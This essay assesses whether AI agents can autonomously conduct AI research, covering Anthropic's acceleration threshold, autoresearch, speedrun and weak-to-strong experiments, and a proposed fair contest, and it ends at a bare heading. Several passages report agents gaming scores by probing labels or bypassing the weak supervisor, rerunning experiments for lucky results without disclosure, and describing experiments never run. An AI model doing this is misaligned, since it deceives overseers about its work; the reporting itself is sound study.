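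### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has a policy that ties its safety precautions to what its models can do. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the version in effect since July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
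2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic also called an overall speedup of more than 2 times "plausible". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

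METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is a fair criticism. The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it gave readers little reason to suspect that the company might already be at the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

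METR had also agreed with Anthropic's February report that the catastrophic risk was very low, while criticising the case for that conclusion. In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key area of research.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is a much stronger statement than the one in August. Companies usually list many risks in such filings because investors can sue over any they leave out, but Anthropic had little commercial reason to make this statement lightly.

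Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Progress over the past year has been about twice as fast, and METR attributes most of the speedup to AI, so on her reading both conditions hold. The policy's wording helps her case because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and requires only a plausible link to AI.

Two things complicate her reading. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic improved faster than average during an earlier part of that period, the speedup by the policy's standard is less than 2. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the speedup relative to a world without AI could be more than 2.

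It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the entire doubling. If it does, and AI causes 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate, which is above METR's central estimate. If AI only has to be the main cause of an overall doubling, the central estimate is right at the threshold.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the published evidence doesn't settle the matter. A reasonable reading may be enough for a precautionary threshold, because a company that waits for proof of a doubling will learn about it only after the faster research has produced several new models.

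### Evidence published after the State of AI Report

Benaich published four weeks before METR, so he could not use its estimate of how fast the models are improving.

The estimate strongly supports Benaich's claim that AI is already helping build better AI. Every version of it shows some acceleration, and METR has ruled out compute as the explanation. He was therefore probably right about the acceleration, although the evidence he cited was weak.

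According to METR, the speed of development has roughly doubled since the period that ended in October 2025, though it could have risen by much less. This is also a better guide to the size of the effect than the rise from under 1% to 26% in the State of AI Report, from which a reader might conclude that development had sped up many times over since February.

The assessment covers only Anthropic, so something particular to that company, such as a good year for hiring, could have contributed. OpenAI's ECI series could help test this. If OpenAI's models also began to improve faster as its researchers took up agents, and compute couldn't explain the change, AI would be a more likely common cause. The series would have to include OpenAI's unreleased models, since Anthropic's public models alone can look like a steady trend with one jump.

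Later measurements may also be less precise. Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the public models' abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

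## Can AI choose what to research?

Agents can already carry out a great deal of AI research, so whether AI can do research without people depends largely on whether agents can decide what is worth researching. Benaich's prediction requires an AI team to set its own agenda. Researchers have tested agents with very different amounts of freedom, from improving a single number to choosing almost any topic. The agents have done best when people decided the most in advance.

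### A fixed goal and a fixed score

Karpathy's autoresearch, the overnight loop of five-minute experiments, leaves the agent very little to decide. A person writes plain-text instructions, and the agent may edit only one file, the 630 lines of code that train a small language model. Each run ends with a score on text the model did not see in training, and the agent undoes the edit unless the score is the best so far.

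The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better.

If each experiment takes five minutes, an agent can run 12 in an hour and 96 in an eight-hour night, ignoring the time it spends deciding what to try. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a session of ten and a half hours, long enough for 126 experiments. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* also gives 126 experiments and reports that the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 2.8%. The largest improvement came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment.

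Some of these gains could be luck, because scores vary a little from run to run. Suppose that none of the agent's edits has any real effect. The first experiment still has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the next has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. After n experiments, the expected number of useless edits that the agent has kept is:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

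This comes to about 4 for 100 experiments and about 6 for 700. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over two days, and that together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Lucky edits would not have helped the larger model, so many of the 20 were probably real.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of programs that tune AI models automatically. He replied that some of the older methods were far weaker than his agent, which can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the autoresearch task, giving each method 24 hours of training time and repeating each trial three times.

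| Method | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.991 |
| Agent that may change only 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random choices for the same 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent that may edit all the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuning algorithm | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a tuning algorithm combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The gap between Opus 4.6 and TPE is much smaller than the variation between repeats, so they effectively tied. TPE contains no knowledge of language models and only tracks which settings have produced good scores. A method can therefore do well at autoresearch without much insight into which ideas are promising. Newer models might beat TPE, but the task would still be a poor test of research taste.

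Anthropic's code-speed test, in which Claude made training code run about 52 times as fast, has the same form, because the code must pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, but that affects Claude and the person equally. Claude is clearly far better at this than a skilled person working for a few hours, though nobody has reported how much faster a person could make the code in a month.

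The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, gives a better idea of where improvements come from. METR (2026) graded all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library, contributed about 21-fold. Deeper ideas contributed only the remaining 1.5-fold or so, which fits Anthropic's claim that most progress is incremental. But the contest time understates how useful a deep idea can be. One early record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training, which developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

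Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR graded all four ideas as shallow to moderate. It cautions that recent human records look similar and that four are too few to show a difference. One of the agents also found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the code silently ignored a setting.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, tested agents more heavily on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 runs. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

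The agents were very good at combining and tuning published ideas. Claude's record relied on another contestant's variant of Muon, which it found only after a restart led it to look through the latest public submissions. The agents sometimes tested a new training method without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, got a poor result and dropped the method, a mistake that a researcher with good taste would avoid. Prime Intellect names SOAP as one method that the agents may have dropped too early, and SOAP later became part of the record-setting combination. The company calls the experiment a lower bound on what agents can do, and both models are now out of date.

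### A fixed problem and a free choice of method

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had to find their own way to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor. This problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers measured how much the agents closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers.

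share of gap recovered = (strong model supervised by weak model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The models being trained had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. People chose the problem and the score, while the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings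 on a forum.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. At eight hours a day, two people would work 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The two people also tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones. Because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, they could fit their methods to the test.

People also influenced the direction of the research more than the 97% suggests. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each piece of data receives. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these hints quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much as the people had, or a little under 69%. The hints therefore added nearly 30 percentage points. But the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed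 workflow.

The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another of their best methods recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as one that had recovered 78%, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective, so the best method may never have been tested in production. They suspect they set up the trial poorly. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with.

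Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries, but an AI team with nobody checking its work could pursue such a result for weeks.

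Wen and colleagues object that agents might not need taste, in the sense of picking directions that turn out well, if they can try enough different ones. Several of the agents' successes came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is a good argument when experiments need little compute, as in this study, where each training run took less than two hours on small models. It is much weaker when testing an idea properly takes a large share of a company's chips, because then somebody has to rule out most ideas in advance.

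Agents have done worse when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a paper from July 2026, describes two case studies in which agents each took their research question from an unpublished paper that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. R&D World reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access and $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

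*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, explains what went wrong. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Their own AI reviews identified many of the weaknesses that experts later found, but the agents just added caveats and carried on. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent. They showed poor research taste, giving up on ambitious ideas too early and sticking with weak ones too long. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways. The paper concludes that agents can do the engineering of AI research but struggle with other critical parts of it.

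Part of the problem may come from the software around the model. Researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University argue in *Pro² Agent* (2026) that agents get stuck because they keep editing code without stating what they think is preventing success. Their system keeps a list of suspected problems and possible solutions, and revises it after each test. If such a list helps on open-ended questions too, agents could get better at changing course even if the underlying model stayed the same.

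Two other projects from September 2026 also started from a problem that people had set. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on retrieving telecom support tickets, found that autonomous research saved time at modest cost but worked best with a person directing it. Pfister (2026) reports that the ScientistTwo system, when given a problem, wrote papers whose methods outperformed the best published ones, and that AI reviewers gave its papers higher average ratings than human papers from leading conferences. Those reviewers were probably easier to impress than the experts in the NeurIPS case studies, who had worked on the questions in those studies themselves.

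### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in the middle of an investigation. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

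The judge preferred suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. With 129 moments, chance could move the 64% by about eight points either way. Still, both models faced the same moments, so the increase is reasonable evidence of improvement.

This result is much weaker evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A colleague shown the same moments might also beat the original choice most of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. When it reran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

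The two results allow a rough estimate of how Mythos Preview would do across a researcher's whole day. Suppose that a share d of the researcher's decisions are detours like those in the test and that the rest are strong moves. The share of decisions on which the model has the better suggestion is then:

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If a quarter of the decisions are detours, the model wins 31% of the time. It wins more than half the time only if detours make up more than about 68% of decisions, and few researchers can take detours that often. The estimate treats every decision as equally important, so it could hide a large benefit if a few detours waste most of the time. It suggests that in spring 2026 Claude was much more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher. Anthropic has not published a later result.

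The test also concerns small decisions within an investigation that someone had already chosen. Anthropic rightly argues that the daily work of research is largely a chain of such decisions, but making them well does not make a pointless project worthwhile.

### When AI picks the problem

Several systems have come up with their own research questions. The best known is The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. In its open-ended mode, it needs no code template from a person. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that one of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a major conference's workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions.

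This was a first, but the standard was low. The team submitted three papers, and one scored high enough. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance of scoring high enough, at least one would do so 97% of the time. People also chose the field and which finished papers to submit.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan describes an experiment designed to remove some of that human selection. He distinguishes between choosing a research area, choosing a question within it and choosing which results to publish. He set the area in a sentence or two, let the agent choose the question, and reported every run. The agent, which ran on an OpenAI model, had to write at least fifteen candidate questions, check them against earlier work, score them and choose one. A different model criticised its five best candidates, and another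 reran the finished study and reviewed the draft.

Each of the five runs produced a complete paper without any research advice from a person. Choosing a topic took 33 to 72 minutes. The topics included how to detect one-year changes in tree cover from satellite data and how to sample farmland to track crop diversity.

AI reviewers from two other companies rated the papers at or near workshop level. Their average overall scores were 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with high marks for correctness and low ones for novelty and generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system's weakest point is still choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't settled in advance.

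The agents also made similar choices. Although no run had access to another's work, all five listed the same set of satellite data among the new technologies to consider, and four built their study on it. The agents in the weak-supervision experiment also converged until people gave them different starting points. This may be a serious problem for an AI team that sets its own agenda, because a thousand copies of a model might pursue only a handful of agendas. Fujimura's procedure partly explains the repeated choice of satellite data, since it required a recent technology with public data, and few technologies qualify.

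Fujimura's earlier trial runs show how strongly the wording of instructions can affect what agents choose to research. When the instructions set the field to computer science, the agents chose subjects such as caching and document retrieval. In one run, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage and similar topics, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's storage. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting problems in society, and 14 of 15 candidates in the next run were about society. An agent given no field and no procedure for choosing picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours.

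The studies were small and ran on a laptop, and only AI reviewers assessed the final papers. None of the five questions was about building better AI models, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Benaich's prediction. It does show that an agent can choose a question and complete a study of it. It also shows that "setting its own agenda" can mean very little if a sentence written by a person has already determined most of it.

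Systems in other sciences have a similar division of labour. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a robot scientist that studies baker's yeast. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), it identified biological questions, proposed experiments to answer them, and used the results to refine its own knowledge. People had chosen the organism and supplied a large body of knowledge about it. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of the field published on 4 December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems even as AI takes over large-scale exploration. Their forecast matches the results of most of these experiments so far.

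### Learning taste from failures

In his essay for Air Street Press, Benaich argues that to learn taste, a model needs the rejected options and dead ends that published papers leave out. He describes a genome-editing group at Cambridge, led by his friend Alasdair Russell, that records its discussions as a branching graph. Each idea is a point on the graph. A branch splits when a meeting produces two plausible experiments and ends when somebody drops the idea.

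Benaich would record six things about each decision:

- the evidence available at the time
- every option considered, including those dismissed in a sentence
- the expected result, confidence and cost for each option
- the choice and the reason for it
- what happened next
- how the result changed the scientist's view

Researchers would have to write down their expectations before they knew the outcome, because hindsight makes uncertain results look inevitable. They would also have to record why an experiment failed. A model trained only on the fact that an experiment failed can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis from a spoiled chemical or a sample that was too small. Published negative results often leave out this information too. Benaich cites a review of 234 negative medical studies, of which only 30% discussed whether they had enough data to detect an effect.

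Even perfect records of a laboratory's decisions don't show how the experiments it rejected would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a laboratory chooses one of five experiments on 100 occasions, it has 500 options on record but only 100 outcomes. A model trained on these records could learn to imitate the laboratory's choices, but it couldn't learn whether the other 400 experiments would have been better. It might also treat local circumstances as general lessons. If the laboratory never chooses experiments that need a microscope it doesn't have, the model might learn to rate such experiments as rarely worthwhile.

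Benaich proposes sometimes running the second choice as well. If the laboratory did this for one decision in ten, it would gain ten direct comparisons between its favourite and an alternative. This would be expensive in biology, but in AI research, agents can run many of the alternatives overnight and automatically record every failed attempt. Wen and colleagues suggest using such logs to train future research agents. AI companies are therefore unusually well placed to collect the data Benaich wants. Anthropic could run its next-step test because its researchers already work in a tool that keeps logs.

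It remains unclear whether taste learned in this way would work elsewhere. To find out, Benaich proposes giving one model only published papers and another both papers and decision records, then asking each to rank possible experiments in unfamiliar projects. The records would have to improve the rankings in other laboratories and fields. If they helped only in the laboratory that produced them, the model would have learned that laboratory's habits. Nobody seems to have run this test, and Benaich calls such records promising but not ready for training.

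### Why research is harder to learn than Go

Benaich's comparison with AlphaGo is useful because playing Go also seemed to require something like taste. Strong Go players often choose a move because it looks right, without being able to calculate why. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Decision records would help an AI imitate human researchers, but it would also need something like AlphaGo's games against itself to discover strategies that no person had considered.

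That practice worked because Go gives fast and certain feedback. A game ends with a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of them. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes similar feedback in mathematics and program search. A computer can often check a candidate solution there immediately and at almost no cost, and AI has made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, by contrast, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so an AI scientist has to learn from feedback that is "sparse, delayed, and noisy".

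Automation can speed up feedback when people have narrowed the question enough. Benaich mentions a mobile robot chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with. It averaged 86 experiments a day, close to the number autoresearch runs in a night. Benaich acknowledges that people had chosen the goal and the range of mixtures to search.

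AI research falls between Go and biology in how much feedback it gives. One GPU running five-minute experiments continuously could finish about 105,000 in a year, which would give an AI a lot of practice at choosing small experiments. Choosing an agenda gives far less feedback. A company may train only a few frontier models a year, so an AI that learned only from those outcomes would have very few examples. Each model also combines many changes by many people, which makes it hard to tell whose choice of direction was right.

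The obvious way around this is to judge research directions by small experiments and assume that the results will hold for large models. This has had mixed results so far. Karpathy's improvements carried over to a model with twice as many layers, but the weak-supervision method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear gain. An AI team could practise on small models almost as freely as AlphaGo practised Go, but its judgement about frontier models would improve only to the extent that small experiments predict the results of large ones.

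## What would make the prediction come true

Nearly every term in Benaich's forecast can be read loosely or strictly. On the loosest readings, it came true months before he made it, when agents far outdid two researchers in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment of April 2026, though the agents worked about seven times as many hours and people had chosen the problem. On the strictest readings, somebody would still have to organise a fair contest and publish the result, so the forecast could fail even if AI had become the better researcher.

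### Loose and strict readings

The State of AI Report's scorecard lists the forecast as open without defining any of its terms. The table's last column is a judgement about how much the strict reading lowers the odds.

| Term | Loose reading | Strict reading | Effect of the strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | People may rescue a run that goes wrong | People repair hardware and do nothing else | Small |
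| Team | One agent, or copies of it | Several agents that divide up the work | Very small |
| Beats | A higher score, once | A clear lead over repeated contests | Large |
| Human-led | Researchers without AI | Skilled researchers with the same agents | Large |
| Model research | Tuning the training of a small model | A method that improves frontier models | Large |
| Equal time | The same number of days | The same number of working hours | Moderate |
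| Equal compute | The same chips for experiments | The same total, including the agents' own thinking | Moderate |
| Setting its own agenda | The agents choose the method | The agents choose the question | Large |
| Within twelve months | The win happens by October 2027 | The result is public before Air Street grades it | Moderate |

Autonomy should get easier as agents become more reliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the organisers stepped in three times in the NeurIPS case studies, to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for clearer writing. A referee could overlook the patch, but in a contest the extension would break the equal-time condition.

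The word "team" in the prediction should hardly matter. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which teams of agents did worse than their best member. A single agent might therefore be the stronger entry, and it would be odd for Air Street to reject a win because it came from a single agent.

The definition of "model research" matters much more. METR wants a research leaderboard to correspond to real AI R&D, and gives pretraining a language model as an example. The NanoGPT speedrun qualifies, although its model is tiny. If the win has to come at frontier scale, only a few companies could run the contest, and they would have commercial reasons to keep a winning method secret.

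Air Street has already said how much of the research agenda a person may set. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* discusses last year's forecast of an AI-made discovery and explains that an agent optimising a predefined benchmark "has not chosen a scientific question". A person may choose the broad field but may not supply the central idea. If Air Street keeps to this rule, winning a speedrun won't count, although speedruns are the kind of contest that suits agents best.

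Benaich's twelve months run out in early October 2027, and Air Street grades each year's forecasts in the next edition. Air Street gave only partial credit to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway the 2026 midterm elections, because the vote was still a month away. An AI team that won in November 2027 would presumably be too late, and some of the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher also fall after the deadline.

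### People with AI against AI alone

Current practice suggests that the human-led team should also have agents. In that case, the AI team can win only if human leadership makes the agents' work worse overall. For example, if a group of agents would score 50 points on its own, a human-led team with the same agents could also expect about 50 by leaving them alone.

That could happen in two ways. One is that people could overrule the agents and be wrong more often than right. Say they overrule 40 decisions of equal importance, improving the outcome 15 times and worsening it 25 times. On balance they have made ten decisions worse, even if they are excellent researchers by ordinary standards. The result depends on who is right when people and agents disagree, because the many decisions on which they agree would be the same either way.

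Waiting for human approval could also slow a team down. If agents need approval for each large experiment and the researchers work eight hours a day, a request made in the evening waits until morning. An AI team that approves its own experiments avoids this delay, so it might win even with slightly worse judgement than its opponents. Such a win would show that supervision slows research, but it would be little evidence of the AI team's research taste.

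METR (2026) expects people who use AI efficiently to do at least as well as either people or AI alone. But it notes that people don't always do so, citing its 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The results of the weak-supervision experiment were also mixed, since the agents did better with vague hints from people and worse with a detailed workflow.

An organiser could avoid the problem by barring the human team from using AI. This would greatly improve the AI team's chances, but hardly anyone does model research without AI any more, so a win would be weak evidence about whether a company still needs its researchers.

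The people and the agents must also work separately. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* could not directly compare the human-led and agent-led efforts because they had not been independent. If either group starts from what the other learned, nobody can tell which deserves credit for the result.

### Whether thinking counts as compute

An agent uses chips to think as well as to run experiments, so "equal compute" could mean equal chips for experiments, without counting thinking, or equal chips for the two combined.

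In most of METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost, and the agents themselves made up the rest. If a contest allowed each side $100,000 of experiments but didn't count the cost of the agents' thinking, an AI team with those proportions would use another $11,000 to $43,000 of compute. METR says its setup probably wasted experiments, so thinking could be a larger share of the cost in a well-run contest.

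If AI thinking were free, the human-led team would benefit too. Four researchers who each spent $23,000 a day on agents, the highest figure Udinmwen reports from OpenAI, would spend almost $2.8 million in 30 working days. A single budget would make both teams choose between more thinking and more experiments, and choosing well is part of research taste.

However, more thinking may not improve results much. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found no significant link between an agent's results and either its total token cost (the cost of the text its model reads and writes) or its running time. But those tasks had fixed goals, and long deliberation could help a team more when it has to choose its own question.

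Benaich also mentions only time and compute, so the human-led team's salaries don't count against it. METR converts everything to dollars, including labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, four researchers working 40 hours a week for six weeks cost $144,000, which the AI team could spend on chips if the rule were equal spending.

### Earlier comparisons

METR's RE-Bench (2024) automatically scored agents and human experts on the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. The agents did better than the experts under short time limits and worse under long ones. PaperBench (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, showed a similar crossover. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the best agent scored 27% and people scored 41% on a matched set of papers.

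METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks every apple it can reach, leaving none for a second agent of the same kind. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. An organiser could therefore largely decide whether agents or people win by setting the length of the contest.

METR has since turned the crossover into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with an agent. Two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR, in effect, that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR values at roughly $2,500. In July 2026, the agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000. If an agent with a $3,000 horizon and people each spent that amount, both would be expected to achieve an improvement of about 1.2%. With $10,000 each, people would be expected to achieve about 4%, and the agent much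 less. The estimate for people is rough, but METR argues that an error in it would not greatly change the speedup at which people overtake the agents.

Newer models seem to keep making progress for longer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 speedrun attempts by 18 models without internet access. The attempts started at 3,290 training steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 41% and then 82% of the gap to the human record. This is some evidence that the weakness on long budgets is fading. The comparison is uneven because many people built the human record over an unknown number of hours and could read each other's work. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

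*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) comes closer to AI improving AI. It compares research agents designed by an AI system with a strong agent designed by people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* counts this project among those in which AI has outperformed human experts. But people chose the benchmark score that the system was improving, so the project would also fail the condition about agendas.

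### Results since the forecast

The day after Benaich published, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only what the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until luck improved their scores, and their write-ups mentioned this barely or not at all.

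InnovationEval tests autonomy and real model research, and the agents had to find their own idea. But people set the goal, and no human team worked with the same budget. Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human technique in training.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a November test that allows more freedom. Its 25 machine-learning challenges give agents 12 hours with powerful chips to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target. Twelve hours is a short time to develop a research agenda, so the test may understate what the models could do with a month.

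*Into the Unknown* (2026) used open questions from American national laboratories, so it falls outside research on AI models. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that none of the 135 submissions from nine agents met all the experts' requirements, that 114 failed an integrity check, and that several agents described experiments they had never run. If those numbers are right, a contest that accepted agents' papers without checking them would be worthless.

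A strict win looks far off from these results, but they go out of date quickly. By the time Epoch AI's main test results came out, developers had already replaced the models it used. Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

### A fair contest

In a contest over research agendas, judges need a common score to compare two teams, but announcing that score sets part of the agenda. A workable compromise is to fix the field and the final test while letting each team choose its own question. All the numbers in the following design are invented.

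Ten AI teams each compete against a different human-led team in one field, such as reinforcement learning or choosing training data. Each human-led team has four experienced researchers, who use the same agents as the AI team. Each AI team gets one page of instructions naming the field, and after that people may repair hardware but not give advice. An auditor checks that the page doesn't suggest a research question, since a single sentence can steer what agents study.

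Every team has six weeks and 64 chips, or about 64,500 chip-hours, to cover both experiments and thinking. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the chips for all twenty teams cost about $3.2 million. Salaries add $1.4 million, so a large AI company could easily afford the contest.

Each team submits one method for training models. The judges use it to train models from scratch, on data neither side has seen and at four times the size either side could test. They average several runs so that no team can win on one lucky run. The score is the percentage of compute the method saves in reaching a fixed level of performance. If the standard method needs 1,000 chip-hours and the new one needs 850, the team scores 15.

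Reviewers' opinions should not decide the winner. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Proposals are also a poor basis for choosing a winner. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which reviewers found a language model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried out the projects. A panel could still read the teams' questions without knowing who wrote them and disqualify any that merely restate the instructions.

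Suppose the ten pairs finish like this:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI team | 18 | 9 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 25 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Human-led team | 12 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Difference | 6 | −2 | 7 | 1 | −4 | 11 | −1 | 8 | −1 | 5 | 3 |

The AI teams won six pairs out of ten, and their average score was 25% higher. A company could put that in a headline, but the result is too close to call. The differences vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 5.0 points, so the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is:

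2.26 × 5.0 / √10 ≈ 3.6 points

The true average difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to 6.6, a range that includes zero. With this much variation, either side would need an average lead of more than 3.6 points for the result to be convincing. Forty pairs would shrink the margin of error to about 1.6 points, so a three-point lead would be enough. With only three pairs, the margin of error would be more than 12 points, so a single showcase match would be almost no evidence unless one side had a very large lead.

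The design also rewards only discoveries that save compute, a weakness that more pairs can't fix. A team that found a way to make models more honest, for example, would score zero if its method saved no compute. The organisers could add tests for other qualities, but they would still have to decide which kinds of discovery count.

### How Air Street would grade it

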